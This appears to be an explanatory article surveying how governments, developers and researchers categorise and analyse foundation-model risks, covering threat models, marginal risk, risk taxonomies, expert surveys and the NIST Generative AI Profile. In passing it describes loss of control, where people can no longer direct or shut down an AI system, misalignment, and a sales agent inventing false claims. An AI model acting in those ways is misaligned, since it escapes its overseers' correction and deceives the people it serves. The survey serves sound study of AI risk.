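# Risk categories and risk-analysis frameworks for foundation models

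## What a risk category is and how risk analysis works

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers tend to say "foundation model", while EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time.

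Governments, developers and researchers keep lists of risk categories, which are named groups of harms that foundation models could cause, such as cyberattacks or discrimination. Some lists only describe the categories, while priority lists identify those that call for testing, reporting or safeguards. The categories range from catastrophic risks, which are very large, sudden or irreversible (such as an engineered pandemic), to societal harms, which affect many people and often build up slowly (such as discrimination and job loss). Documents seldom give catastrophic risks and societal harms equal weight, partly because engineers developed risk analysis for products with a fixed purpose.

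### Why many uses make a list hard to draw up

Risk analysis normally starts from who will operate a product, where, and for what purpose. The maker of an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, knows all three. Even when these facts are known, many groups can be affected. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard whose worked example, the self-driving car, covers pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates as well as drivers. However, all of these groups have some connection to a car on a road.

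Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) observed in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that the social impact of a specific system with specific users is easier to reason about than that of a foundation model, which others could adapt to any number of unforeseen systems. They added that every adapted system inherits the flaws of the underlying model, so the same bias can appear in a hiring tool and a medical assistant. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because a firm that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purpose) is both a customer and a producer. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on where one party's duty to analyse risk should end and the next party's begin.

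Lists drawn up under these conditions tend to be long, which makes it hard to pick out the relevant risks. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) noted in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that practitioners have plenty of catalogues and benchmarks but little help in working out which risks matter for their particular use.

### The steps of risk analysis

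Safety engineering defines risk as the probability that a harm occurs, combined with the severity of that harm. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) adopts this definition and distinguishes harms from risk sources, the things that can cause them. Published lists of risks often mix the two, putting harms such as "job loss" alongside sources such as "cyber capability", which could lead to several harms.

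Analysts first identify risks by brainstorming, going through checklists, consulting experts and reading reports of past incidents. Incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that these may reflect what drew publicity more than what was most frequent or severe. A harm with no precedent has no incident reports, so analysts can identify it only through expert judgment or imagined scenarios.

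Next comes the threat model, a step-by-step account of how one particular harm could come about. Ziosi and colleagues sketch one for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A moderately resourced criminal group picks small and medium-sized firms as targets. It uses AI to harvest email addresses, to generate the malicious software and to write convincing messages that carry it. Each step now takes less skill and less time, so the group attacks more often and succeeds more often, and the firms lose more money. (In ordinary computer security a threat model covers dangers *to* a system. In AI policy the term often covers dangers *from* one.)

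A threat model of this kind identifies quantities the analyst can estimate. In the simplest version, expected yearly loss equals the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the loss per success. Suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs €50,000. The expected loss is €1 million. If they make 2,000 attempts with an unprotected model and 3% succeed, the expected loss rises to €3 million. Real exercises use many more parameters, which analysts often have to estimate from benchmark scores or expert guesses. Analysts may also settle for words instead of numbers, for instance in a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high impact".

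The formula has a well-known weakness. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths and the certainty of 100 deaths both come to 100 expected deaths, though few people would treat them alike. Some of the most disputed categories also hardly fit the formula. Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down an AI system, has no historical record from which to estimate a probability. For discrimination, the difficulty is estimating severity. Ziosi and colleagues find that harms to human rights are hard to estimate clearly even on rough qualitative scales.

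Someone then has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and older industries set numerical limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. These thresholds are a proxy for risk and do not measure it. Ziosi and colleagues consider them poorly suited to harms that testing the model cannot reveal, such as harm to fundamental rights. This partly explains why lists organised around thresholds contain so few societal harms.

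Whether a risk is acceptable is also partly a moral question. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that the answer should reflect what society as a whole finds acceptable, and that a company's engineers or managers should not decide it alone. In practice, developers largely make these decisions themselves, and there is no established way to check their decisions before release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped produce.

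If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards. Product-safety standards rank safeguards by reliability: safe design first, then guards, then warnings and instructions. For a foundation model, safe design might mean removing dangerous material from the training data, a guard might be a filter that blocks harmful answers, and the instructions would include rules for users. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that removing data can keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects but is much less effective against simple tendencies such as toxic language. If that holds up, the most reliable kind of safeguard works better against help with weapons than against everyday abuse.

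Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose that account bans and filters in the ransomware example cut attempts to 1,600 and the success rate to 2.5%. The expected loss falls from €3 million to €2 million, and the developer must judge whether that is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer revises the safeguards or holds the model back. There is no agreed way to add up residual risks across categories, so there is no agreed answer to whether one unacceptable risk should stop a release when all the others seem acceptable.

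### Marginal risk

Criminals would have taken €1 million of the €2 million anyway. The other €1 million is the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a six-step procedure for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, records how much of this crime already happens, and records the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model makes the threat worse, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions. Existing defences matter a good deal in one of their cases, spear-phishing (fraudulent email aimed at a chosen person), because email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person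 or a machine wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

Assessments of marginal risk go out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that an AI agent in a competition had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminal and state-linked groups were using such systems.

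The choice of baseline is another problem. Developers have compared new models with human performance, the world at an earlier date, their own previous models and competitors' models. If the baseline rises with each release, each increase in risk can look small even as the total grows. For example, if each of fifteen releases increased risk by 5% over the previous one, the total risk would more than double.

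Testing for marginal risk can also remove whole categories from a list. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It leaves loss of control and systemic risks out of its risk identification because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse than closed release does. That is a reasonable boundary for a document about openness, and their companion framework for frontier models in general does cover loss of control. But someone who reads only the open-weight list could easily take the omission to mean that these risks are small, rather than that open release isn't known to increase them. Tse and colleagues are stricter about residual risk, and want evaluations to trigger action at a lower level of capability than for a closed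 model, because users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and the developer cannot recall it.

### One email, four lists

Suppose a criminal poses as a supplier and uses a model to write thousands of emails pressing small firms to pay a false invoice. Where this fraud appears on a list of risks depends on how the list is organized.

Many lists sort risks by cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (meaning risks from wide deployment across society), and puts scams under malicious use. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Governing General Purpose AI*, a policy brief that maps nine risks in a similar way, puts phishing under misuse, as a form of cyber crime. The invoice fraud thus shares a category with biological weapons, because in both cases someone intends harm. But if a company's automated sales agent invents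 false claims that nobody requested, the deceptive message is a malfunction. And if fraud becomes so common that people stop trusting email, that loss of trust is a systemic risk.

Sorting risks by type of harm makes the criminal's intention irrelevant. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish economic, physical, diffuse societal and rights-based harms. The invoice fraud is an economic harm, so it falls in a different category from biological weapons, which cause physical harm. Lost wages would fall in the same category as the fraud, even though they need not involve a criminal.

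A list sorted by model capability may leave out the email. Most developers' safety frameworks sort risks this way and concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyber operations and autonomous behaviour. Writing a polite, plausible request for payment requires none of these. The email might count as part of a cyberattack if it also carried malicious software, or as manipulation if it were part of a vast campaign. Otherwise the relevant capability is writing fluent prose, which every chatbot can do, so every model on the market would meet a threshold set at that level.

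The remaining option is to sort risks by who suffers the harm: the clerk who paid, the firm that lost the money, perhaps customers whose data leaked. Small businesses would then have their own heading, which might include both the fraud and an unfair credit-scoring tool that has nothing to do with crime. A list like this can show that several unrelated harms affect the same people, whereas the other arrangements put those harms under separate headings. However, it gives developers less guidance on what to change in the model.

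### The first lists and their successors

Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in a 2021 report. They rejected "language model" as too narrow because similar models handled images and other data. They also rejected "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that these models were unfinished and that others would build on them. The report covered inequity, misuse, environmental impact, law and economics in separate chapters and did not rank them.

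A more systematic list followed in December of that year. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a study led from the AI company DeepMind, described 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation harms
- malicious uses, including fraud and scams
- harms from human-computer interaction, such as excessive trust in a human-like chatbot
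- automation, access and environmental harms

Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk "observed" or "anticipated", depending on whether it had appeared in practice. The six areas are defined in different ways: "malicious uses" is a cause, "misinformation harms" is a type of harm, and the chatbot area is a kind of product. The taxonomy includes help with code for weapons but leaves out risks that depended on capabilities several years away, including most of what people now call catastrophic risk. Weidinger and colleagues called it a snapshot that would need updating.

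Larger and more specialised works are now used instead. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) tabulates several, including a repository that classifies each risk by cause and by domain, and a list of 13 systemic categories ranging from control to warfare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is now the usual reference for the state of the evidence. Its selection of risks is nearly the reverse of the 2021 selection. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of capability and omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, all of which its 2025 edition covered. It leaves such broader concerns to bodies like the UN's scientific panel on AI.

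### Kinds of document

The obligations attached to a listed risk category depend on the kind of document that lists it. Statutes, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, create legal duties. SB 53, for example, sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks and for incident reports. A code of practice adds detail to a statute. Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is meant to help them comply with mandatory duties in the AI Act. Voluntary guidance, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, is not backed by such duties. Both frameworks can cover a broad range of risks because a longer list does not expose anyone to fines.

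Companies write two other kinds of document. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on the most severe risks of its models. It typically consists of conditional promises, such as to tighten security and restrict access if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model, and the usual penalty for breaking it is a closed account. The invoice fraud falls under the usage policy, so a developer can forbid it outright and still have no threshold for it in its safety framework.

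A scientific review, such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is not binding and makes no policy recommendations, so it can cover labour-market effects or damage to critical thinking without saying who should act on them. The boundaries between these kinds of document shift. For example, developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and SB 53 now regulates what they disclose in them.

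## Lists compiled by researchers from papers, laws and company rules

Several research groups have compiled lists of risks from laws, company policies and academic papers. They record every risk that appears in each document and sort the results into common categories. The lists make it easy to see which risks appear in laws but not in company rules, or in papers but not in laws. They are much weaker evidence of how important each risk is, though readers tend to assume that a risk that appears in fifty documents must matter more than one that appears in two.

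### What laws and usage policies prohibited in 2024

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) bases its list of risks entirely on government and company policies. Researchers at Stanford University, Virginia Tech, the company Virtue AI and seven other institutions collected eight government policies: two EU laws, five Chinese regulations, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. They added 16 policies from nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Cohere, Mistral, Stability AI, DeepSeek and Baidu). Because some developers spread their rules over several documents, the team grouped the 16 policies into 13 sets. Two of the sets are OpenAI's, one from before a January 2024 revision and one from after.

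The team built its categories up from the exact wording of its sources. OpenAI's policy, for example, barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional had reviewed it. Google's policy for its Gemma models barred the unlicensed practice of any profession, including accounting. The researchers recorded specific kinds of advice at the fourth and lowest level, and grouped them at the third level under "advice in heavily regulated industries". That category and automated decision-making both belong to a second-level group called "operational misuses", which falls under one of four top-level headings. The team did this by hand because a language model might have invented entries.

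| Top-level heading | Second level | Third level | Fourth level |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Content safety risks | 5 | 17 | 79 |
| Societal risks | 5 | 14 | 52 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 4 | 8 | 145 |
| Total | 16 | 45 | 314 |

Of the 314 categories, 132 (42%) come from pairing every item on one short list with every item on another. For discrimination, the researchers paired each of 20 protected characteristics, such as age or religion, with each of three types of discriminatory activity, which produced 60 categories. For privacy, they paired types of violation with types of data and got 72. Listing the characteristics and activities separately would have given 23 discrimination categories instead of 60, from the same documents.

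Four third-level categories appeared in every company's policies: privacy violations, sensitive types of data, harassment, and a catch-all for other crimes. Three more were each missing from only one company's policies: celebrating suffering, monetised sexual content, and child sexual abuse content. The policies agreed less on the details. The researchers found 11 forms of harassment across the policies, from threats to doxxing (publishing someone's private details), but no single company listed more than six.

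Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, specifically prohibited non-consensual nudity. Only OpenAI's revised policy covered attempts to deter people from voting or otherwise taking part in democracy. Four categories appeared only in the policies of the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu: offensive language, disrupting social order, unfair market practices and fraudulent schemes. Chinese law probably explains much of this, since the two companies' policies cover nearly all of the 20 third-level categories in China's 2023 rules on generative AI, including political offences that the researchers regard as censorship.

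A company may prohibit conduct that its policy does not specifically mention. Mistral had no specific prohibitions on societal risks and relied on a general ban on illegal content. Election fraud would therefore break Mistral's rules as well as OpenAI's, but the tally records a prohibition only for OpenAI.

The US executive order warned against using AI to undermine workers' rights, worsen job quality, encourage undue surveillance of workers or disrupt the labour force. The researchers named this category "disempowering workers" and found it in none of the 13 sets of company policies. Part of the reason may be that usage policies govern misuse by customers, whereas many job losses would come from customers using the product as intended, which a developer that sells automation can hardly forbid. That doesn't explain why the policies leave out workplace surveillance, which they could easily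 restrict.

Governments also attached duties to only some of the risks they described. The two EU laws, the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act, together mention 23 third-level categories. Many of these appear only in recitals, the non-binding introductory passages that explain a law's aims. The researchers found mandatory requirements in the AI Act for only 7 of the 23. They suggest that lawmakers often limit binding rules to what companies can feasibly comply with.

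Some of the other national counts are less reliable. The US order has 20 third-level categories according to a figure caption, but 16 according to the text. The text also puts the number of categories shared by the EU, the United States and China at seven, but then lists ten. The totals in the table above add up, but comparisons between countries are best treated as approximate.

The researchers left out frontier safety frameworks because they wanted categories that companies legally prohibit, which are easiest to compare with binding prohibitions in government policies. A safety framework instead guides the developer's own decision about whether to release a model. The exclusion is sensible, but it means the list mostly describes what customers might do wrong. The closest category to loss of control is "autonomous unsafe operation of systems", which concerns customers who connect a model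 to machinery or other systems without human oversight. Only 6 of the 13 sets discussed it explicitly. Readers who want to know whether developers worried about losing control of their own models would have to look in the excluded frameworks.

These rules date from 2023 and the first half of 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and company policies can change quickly. In a single revision in January 2024, OpenAI removed explicit categories for military uses and depictions of violence, shortened the passages on computer security, and added detail on political manipulation and defamation. Workers were absent from company policies in 2024, but current usage policies may differ.

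### 1,725 entries, sorted by cause and by harm

A group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started from research literature instead. In *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues set out to collect every broad classification of AI risks and put the contents into one public database. The first version held 777 risks from 43 documents, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models. In its *Repository Update* (December 2025), the MIT AI Risk Initiative announced nine more frameworks and about 200 more risk categories, which brought the database to its latest size of 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

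The initial search produced 17,288 records. Software that learns from a reviewer's choices ranked them by likely relevance, and the team stopped after screening 7,945, when further screening seemed unlikely to find anything useful. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified. The team excluded documents about a single type of risk, a single industry or a single country, and anything not in English. The count for weapons therefore includes a general taxonomy with one line on engineered pandemics but excludes papers devoted entirely to that subject.

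An "entry" is a category or subcategory from one of the documents. A paper with a heading for privacy risks and a subheading for leaks of personal data adds two entries, and if nine other papers copy the heading, they add nine more. The 1,725 entries therefore cover far fewer than 1,725 different risks. Slattery and colleagues built the database partly to reduce this repetition. They also wanted to address the use of one word for several risks. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model revealing its training data or to government surveillance.

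Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries twice. Their causal taxonomy classifies each harm by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The invoice fraud from the previous section would count as human, intentional and post-deployment, and the automated sales agent that invents claims as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. Of the entries with enough detail to sort, 42% concern harms caused by AI systems and 38% harms caused by human decisions, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Intentional and unintentional harms each account for 35%. Harms after deployment account for 62% and harms before it for only 13%. They suggest that this imbalance could lead people to overlook dangers from development itself.

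The domain taxonomy sorts the same entries by the kind of hazard or harm, into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and scams |
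| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; risks from interacting AI systems |

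The first six domains match the six areas of the 2021 Weidinger taxonomy almost one for one. The seventh covers most of the risks that taxonomy left out as too far off, including misalignment, in which AI systems act against the goals or values of their designers or users.

Over three-quarters of the documents cover the seventh domain, and over three-quarters cover socioeconomic and environmental harm. As a group, researchers who write general taxonomies therefore cover both sides of the divide between catastrophic risk and societal harm. But individual documents cover only 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range from 1 to 20. Only two documents cover AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could be harmed.

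The sorting involved many judgement calls. For example, coders had to choose a single category for an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which could belong under "cyberattacks and weapons" or "dangerous capabilities". Slattery and colleagues did not have two people independently extract and code every document, and they have not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. The database also has no information on how likely or severe the risks are.

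### Experts rank the 24 subdomains

Much the same team later ran a Delphi study of experts to fill that last gap, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which participants can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Participants rated only risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk.

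For each risk, experts estimated the harm it would cause in the five years to late 2030 by each dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they take cost-effective steps.

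Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, but the experts still gave each one at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe on average. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

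Three of those five are usually classed as societal harms. The experts evidently thought that gradual harms could become catastrophic and that modest safeguards would not reduce the danger much. Saeri and colleagues argue that the danger persists partly because of economies of scale in computing and because wealth and political power reinforce each other. A developer cannot fix either by changing its model, which may be one reason such risks seldom appear in frontier safety frameworks.

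The severity scale also made it easier for economic harms to count as catastrophic. It puts $100 billion in losses on the same level as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, a rate few people would accept. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They set the financial threshold at $10 billion in a pilot, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Under this scale, an expert who expected large job losses but no deaths could report a substantial chance of "catastrophe", which a reader could easily take to mean something much worse.

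There are other reasons to treat the probabilities with caution. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each of them rated the risks they had chosen to specialise in. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good general forecasters do. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, though some of the difference from the survey is due to the tournaments' much higher threshold for a catastrophe, which in one case was 800 million deaths.

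The study also does not clearly rank the most severe risks. The top five have mean severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, which is practically a tie. The order changed when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick their three biggest concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation. Overreliance on AI came eighth by this method but twentieth by severity.

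### Eight topics at the frontier of capability

The writers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* used neither counts nor expert scores to choose their topics. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept what they call "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Eight topics made it into the report:

- Malicious use: AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks
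- Malfunctions: reliability problems; loss of control
- Systemic risks (from wide deployment across society): effects on the labour market; risks to human autonomy

The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, singled out misuse, control and cybersecurity as dangers of frontier AI, and separately recognised broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered both groups. The 2026 edition covers only the first, so it leaves out topics such as bias and privacy. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, says this change followed extensive consultation. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback, but the writing team had the final say.

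Bengio argues for the narrower scope on the grounds that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier, so careful analysis is most useful there. This reasoning concerns where a review of the evidence can help, not which harms are larger. The narrower scope excludes privacy, which all nine developers in the 2024 comparison covered in their policies, and environmental harm, one of the five risks that the Delphi panel still gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe after pragmatic mitigations.

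The scope covers both catastrophic and societal harms, as long as advancing capability drives the risk. It includes everyday scams and effects on the labour market and human autonomy. It excludes bias in hiring tools, however many people the bias affects, because older and simpler systems were already biased.

### Rules in countries without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, published in August 2026, covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills published by 30 July 2026 and coded individual provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

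To exclude rules about AI in general, Schwab and colleagues tested whether each document was specific to general-purpose AI. A document could qualify by defining general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or by including provisions that respond to risks specific to such models. They treated only two risks as automatically specific, loss of control and help in developing or using CBRN weapons. They reasoned that these risks come from advanced general capabilities and do not arise from narrow systems.

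That rule is defensible, but it biases the sample towards catastrophic risks. It can include a general AI law because of a single clause on loss of control, but it excludes a law devoted to discrimination by AI unless that law defines general-purpose AI or addresses a harm specific to it. The 101 documents therefore cannot show whether these governments pay more attention to catastrophic risks or to societal harms.

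The study does show clearly that official documents can address a subject without giving it legal force. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, yet only 22% of all provisions are in binding law. Japan and Kenya cover all four areas without any binding law, and only the EU has binding rules in all four. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Government prohibitions target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. In that respect, they resemble usage policies more than frontier safety frameworks.

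Schwab and colleagues warn that their totals do not measure how strong the rules are. They recorded roughly one provision per section of a document, so a long guideline can score higher than a short statute. For example, a simple count would put the United Kingdom ahead of the EU on assessing large-scale AI risks. The United Kingdom has ten provisions under which public authorities assess these risks, but none is binding. The EU has a single binding provision on the subject, which obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce what EU law calls systemic risks.

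### What counting mentions can show

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether risks that are mentioned more often are also more severe. The researchers searched for the same 24 risks in 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model coded the relevant passages and people checked the results. The researchers then compared how many companies acknowledged each risk with how likely the Delphi panel thought that risk was to cause severe or catastrophic harm.

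They found no clear relationship. The rank correlation was −0.16, where 1 would mean identical orderings, 0 no relationship and −1 exactly opposite orderings. With only 23 risks to compare (the team left out AI welfare), the margin of error is wide, from −0.54 to 0.28. The data could therefore conceal a weak positive relationship or a fairly strong negative one, but they do rule out the close match that a reader would need in order to use mentions as a guide to severity. The panel's five most severe risks illustrate the spread:

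| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Same, with pragmatic mitigations | Share of 100 largest companies that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 35% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 0% |
| Competitive dynamics (unsafe racing between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% | 0% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | 16% |

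Discrimination, which is not among the five, was the risk companies mentioned most, at 41%. About a third of the top 100 mentioned no AI risk.

The comparison is limited because the Delphi scores are also opinions. Nobody has measured the true size of these risks, so the study compares companies' attention with specialists' judgement. If the specialists overrate dangerous capabilities, the companies' silence about them looks more reasonable. Even so, the companies' attention and the specialists' scores cannot both match the severity of the risks, and companies have obvious reasons to write about other things. Earlier research on corporate reporting found that firms tend to disclose risks to their own finances and neglect those that fall on the public. A bank can lose money and face lawsuits over a discriminatory lending model, whereas the harm from a race between AI developers falls on everyone.

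Companies seem somewhat more likely to mention a risk when their sector is more vulnerable to it. The likelihood of a mention rose by 7.4 percentage points for each extra point of vulnerability that the Delphi panel gave the sector on a five-point scale. Responsibility made no visible difference. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination and 2 acknowledged misalignment. These figures exclude OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because Saeri and colleagues sampled only listed companies.

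How often a risk appears also depends on which documents are counted. The MIT team and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a language model to sort about 1,000 governance documents into the same 24 subdomains. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the risks that appear in the most documents include attacks on AI systems, governance failure and loss of privacy. Those that appear in the fewest include power centralisation and the devaluation of human work. Most of the documents are US government proposals, the majority of them federal, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that the pattern reflects the priorities of that collection, so it may not mean that governments neglect economic harms. Governance failure may also rank high partly because almost any proposal to regulate AI responds to a lack of regulation.

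Counts are more informative about absences, provided that someone has checked what an absence means. Schwab and colleagues recorded a blank only after completing a set search of a country's official sources, and outside experts reviewed each country's results. Their report that South Africa had no rules specific to general-purpose AI by the end of July 2026 is therefore evidence about the country's rules, not missing data. The lack of a category for workers in the 2024 usage policies is informative for a similar reason, because the researchers had read every line of the policies and had a government text that showed what such a rule could look like.

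Changes over time need the same careful interpretation. A tally of topics in the two *International AI Safety Reports* would show several risks disappearing between 2025 and 2026, but only because the second edition has a narrower scope.

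## How the United States and United Kingdom governments narrowed their lists

The US standards agency NIST published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024. It covers twelve risks, from biological weapons to electricity use, without ranking them. Within a year, the US and UK governments had both told their AI testing institutes to focus on security.

### Twelve risks in alphabetical order

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues) describes the profile as a companion to the general AI framework that NIST released in January 2023. Both are voluntary and apply to every sector. President Biden ordered the profile in his October 2023 executive order on AI.

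| Risk in the profile | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for such weapons |
| Confabulation | False statements that a model presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, encouragement of self-harm |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources used to train and run models |
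| Harmful bias and homogenization | Worse results for some groups; output that is too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system or emotional attachment to it |
| Information integrity | Mass production of false or misleading content |
| Information security | Help with hacking and phishing; attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets |
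| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child sexual abuse material, non-consensual sexual images |
| Value chain and component integration | Flaws in data or software from third parties |

CBRN weapons come first only because the list is alphabetical. The invoice fraud from the first section would fall under information security, which includes phishing.

NIST included only risks "unique to, or exacerbated by" generative AI, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) summarises the test. Its staff drew on a public working group of more than 2,500 members, according to the acknowledgements reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. They limited the list to risks already supported by some evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems, which probably explains why loss of control is missing. They included CBRN weapons, although the studies NIST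 cited on biological attacks had found that language models of the time offered little more help than a search engine.

The profile organizes its suggested actions, about 200 in all, by the outcomes in NIST's general framework rather than by risk. That framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and breaks each into numbered outcomes. Under many of these outcomes, the profile has a table of actions with a column listing the risks each action addresses. One action under "measure" is to check training data for bias, copyright infringement, private data, obscenity, extremism, violence and CBRN information, so the table lists several risks for it. Another is to estimate the energy and water that a model consumes, which addresses only environmental impacts.

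A hospital worried mainly about privacy can pick out the actions with that label and skip most of the rest. But NIST left each organisation to decide how much of each risk to tolerate, so two companies could follow the profile, get the same test results and reach opposite decisions about releasing a model.

### New instructions in Washington

The profile remained in place after President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, because it was voluntary guidance and had never drawn legal force from the order. *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI*, an article by the AI auditing company BABL AI, directs readers to the July 2024 text as the current guidance.

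Three days after the revocation, Trump signed his own order to strengthen American dominance in AI and to develop systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The White House applied this policy to NIST in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, instructing the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its general framework. These subjects correspond to three of the twelve risks in the profile: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. The instruction did not mention the profile, but a framework revised this way would no longer match its companion document.

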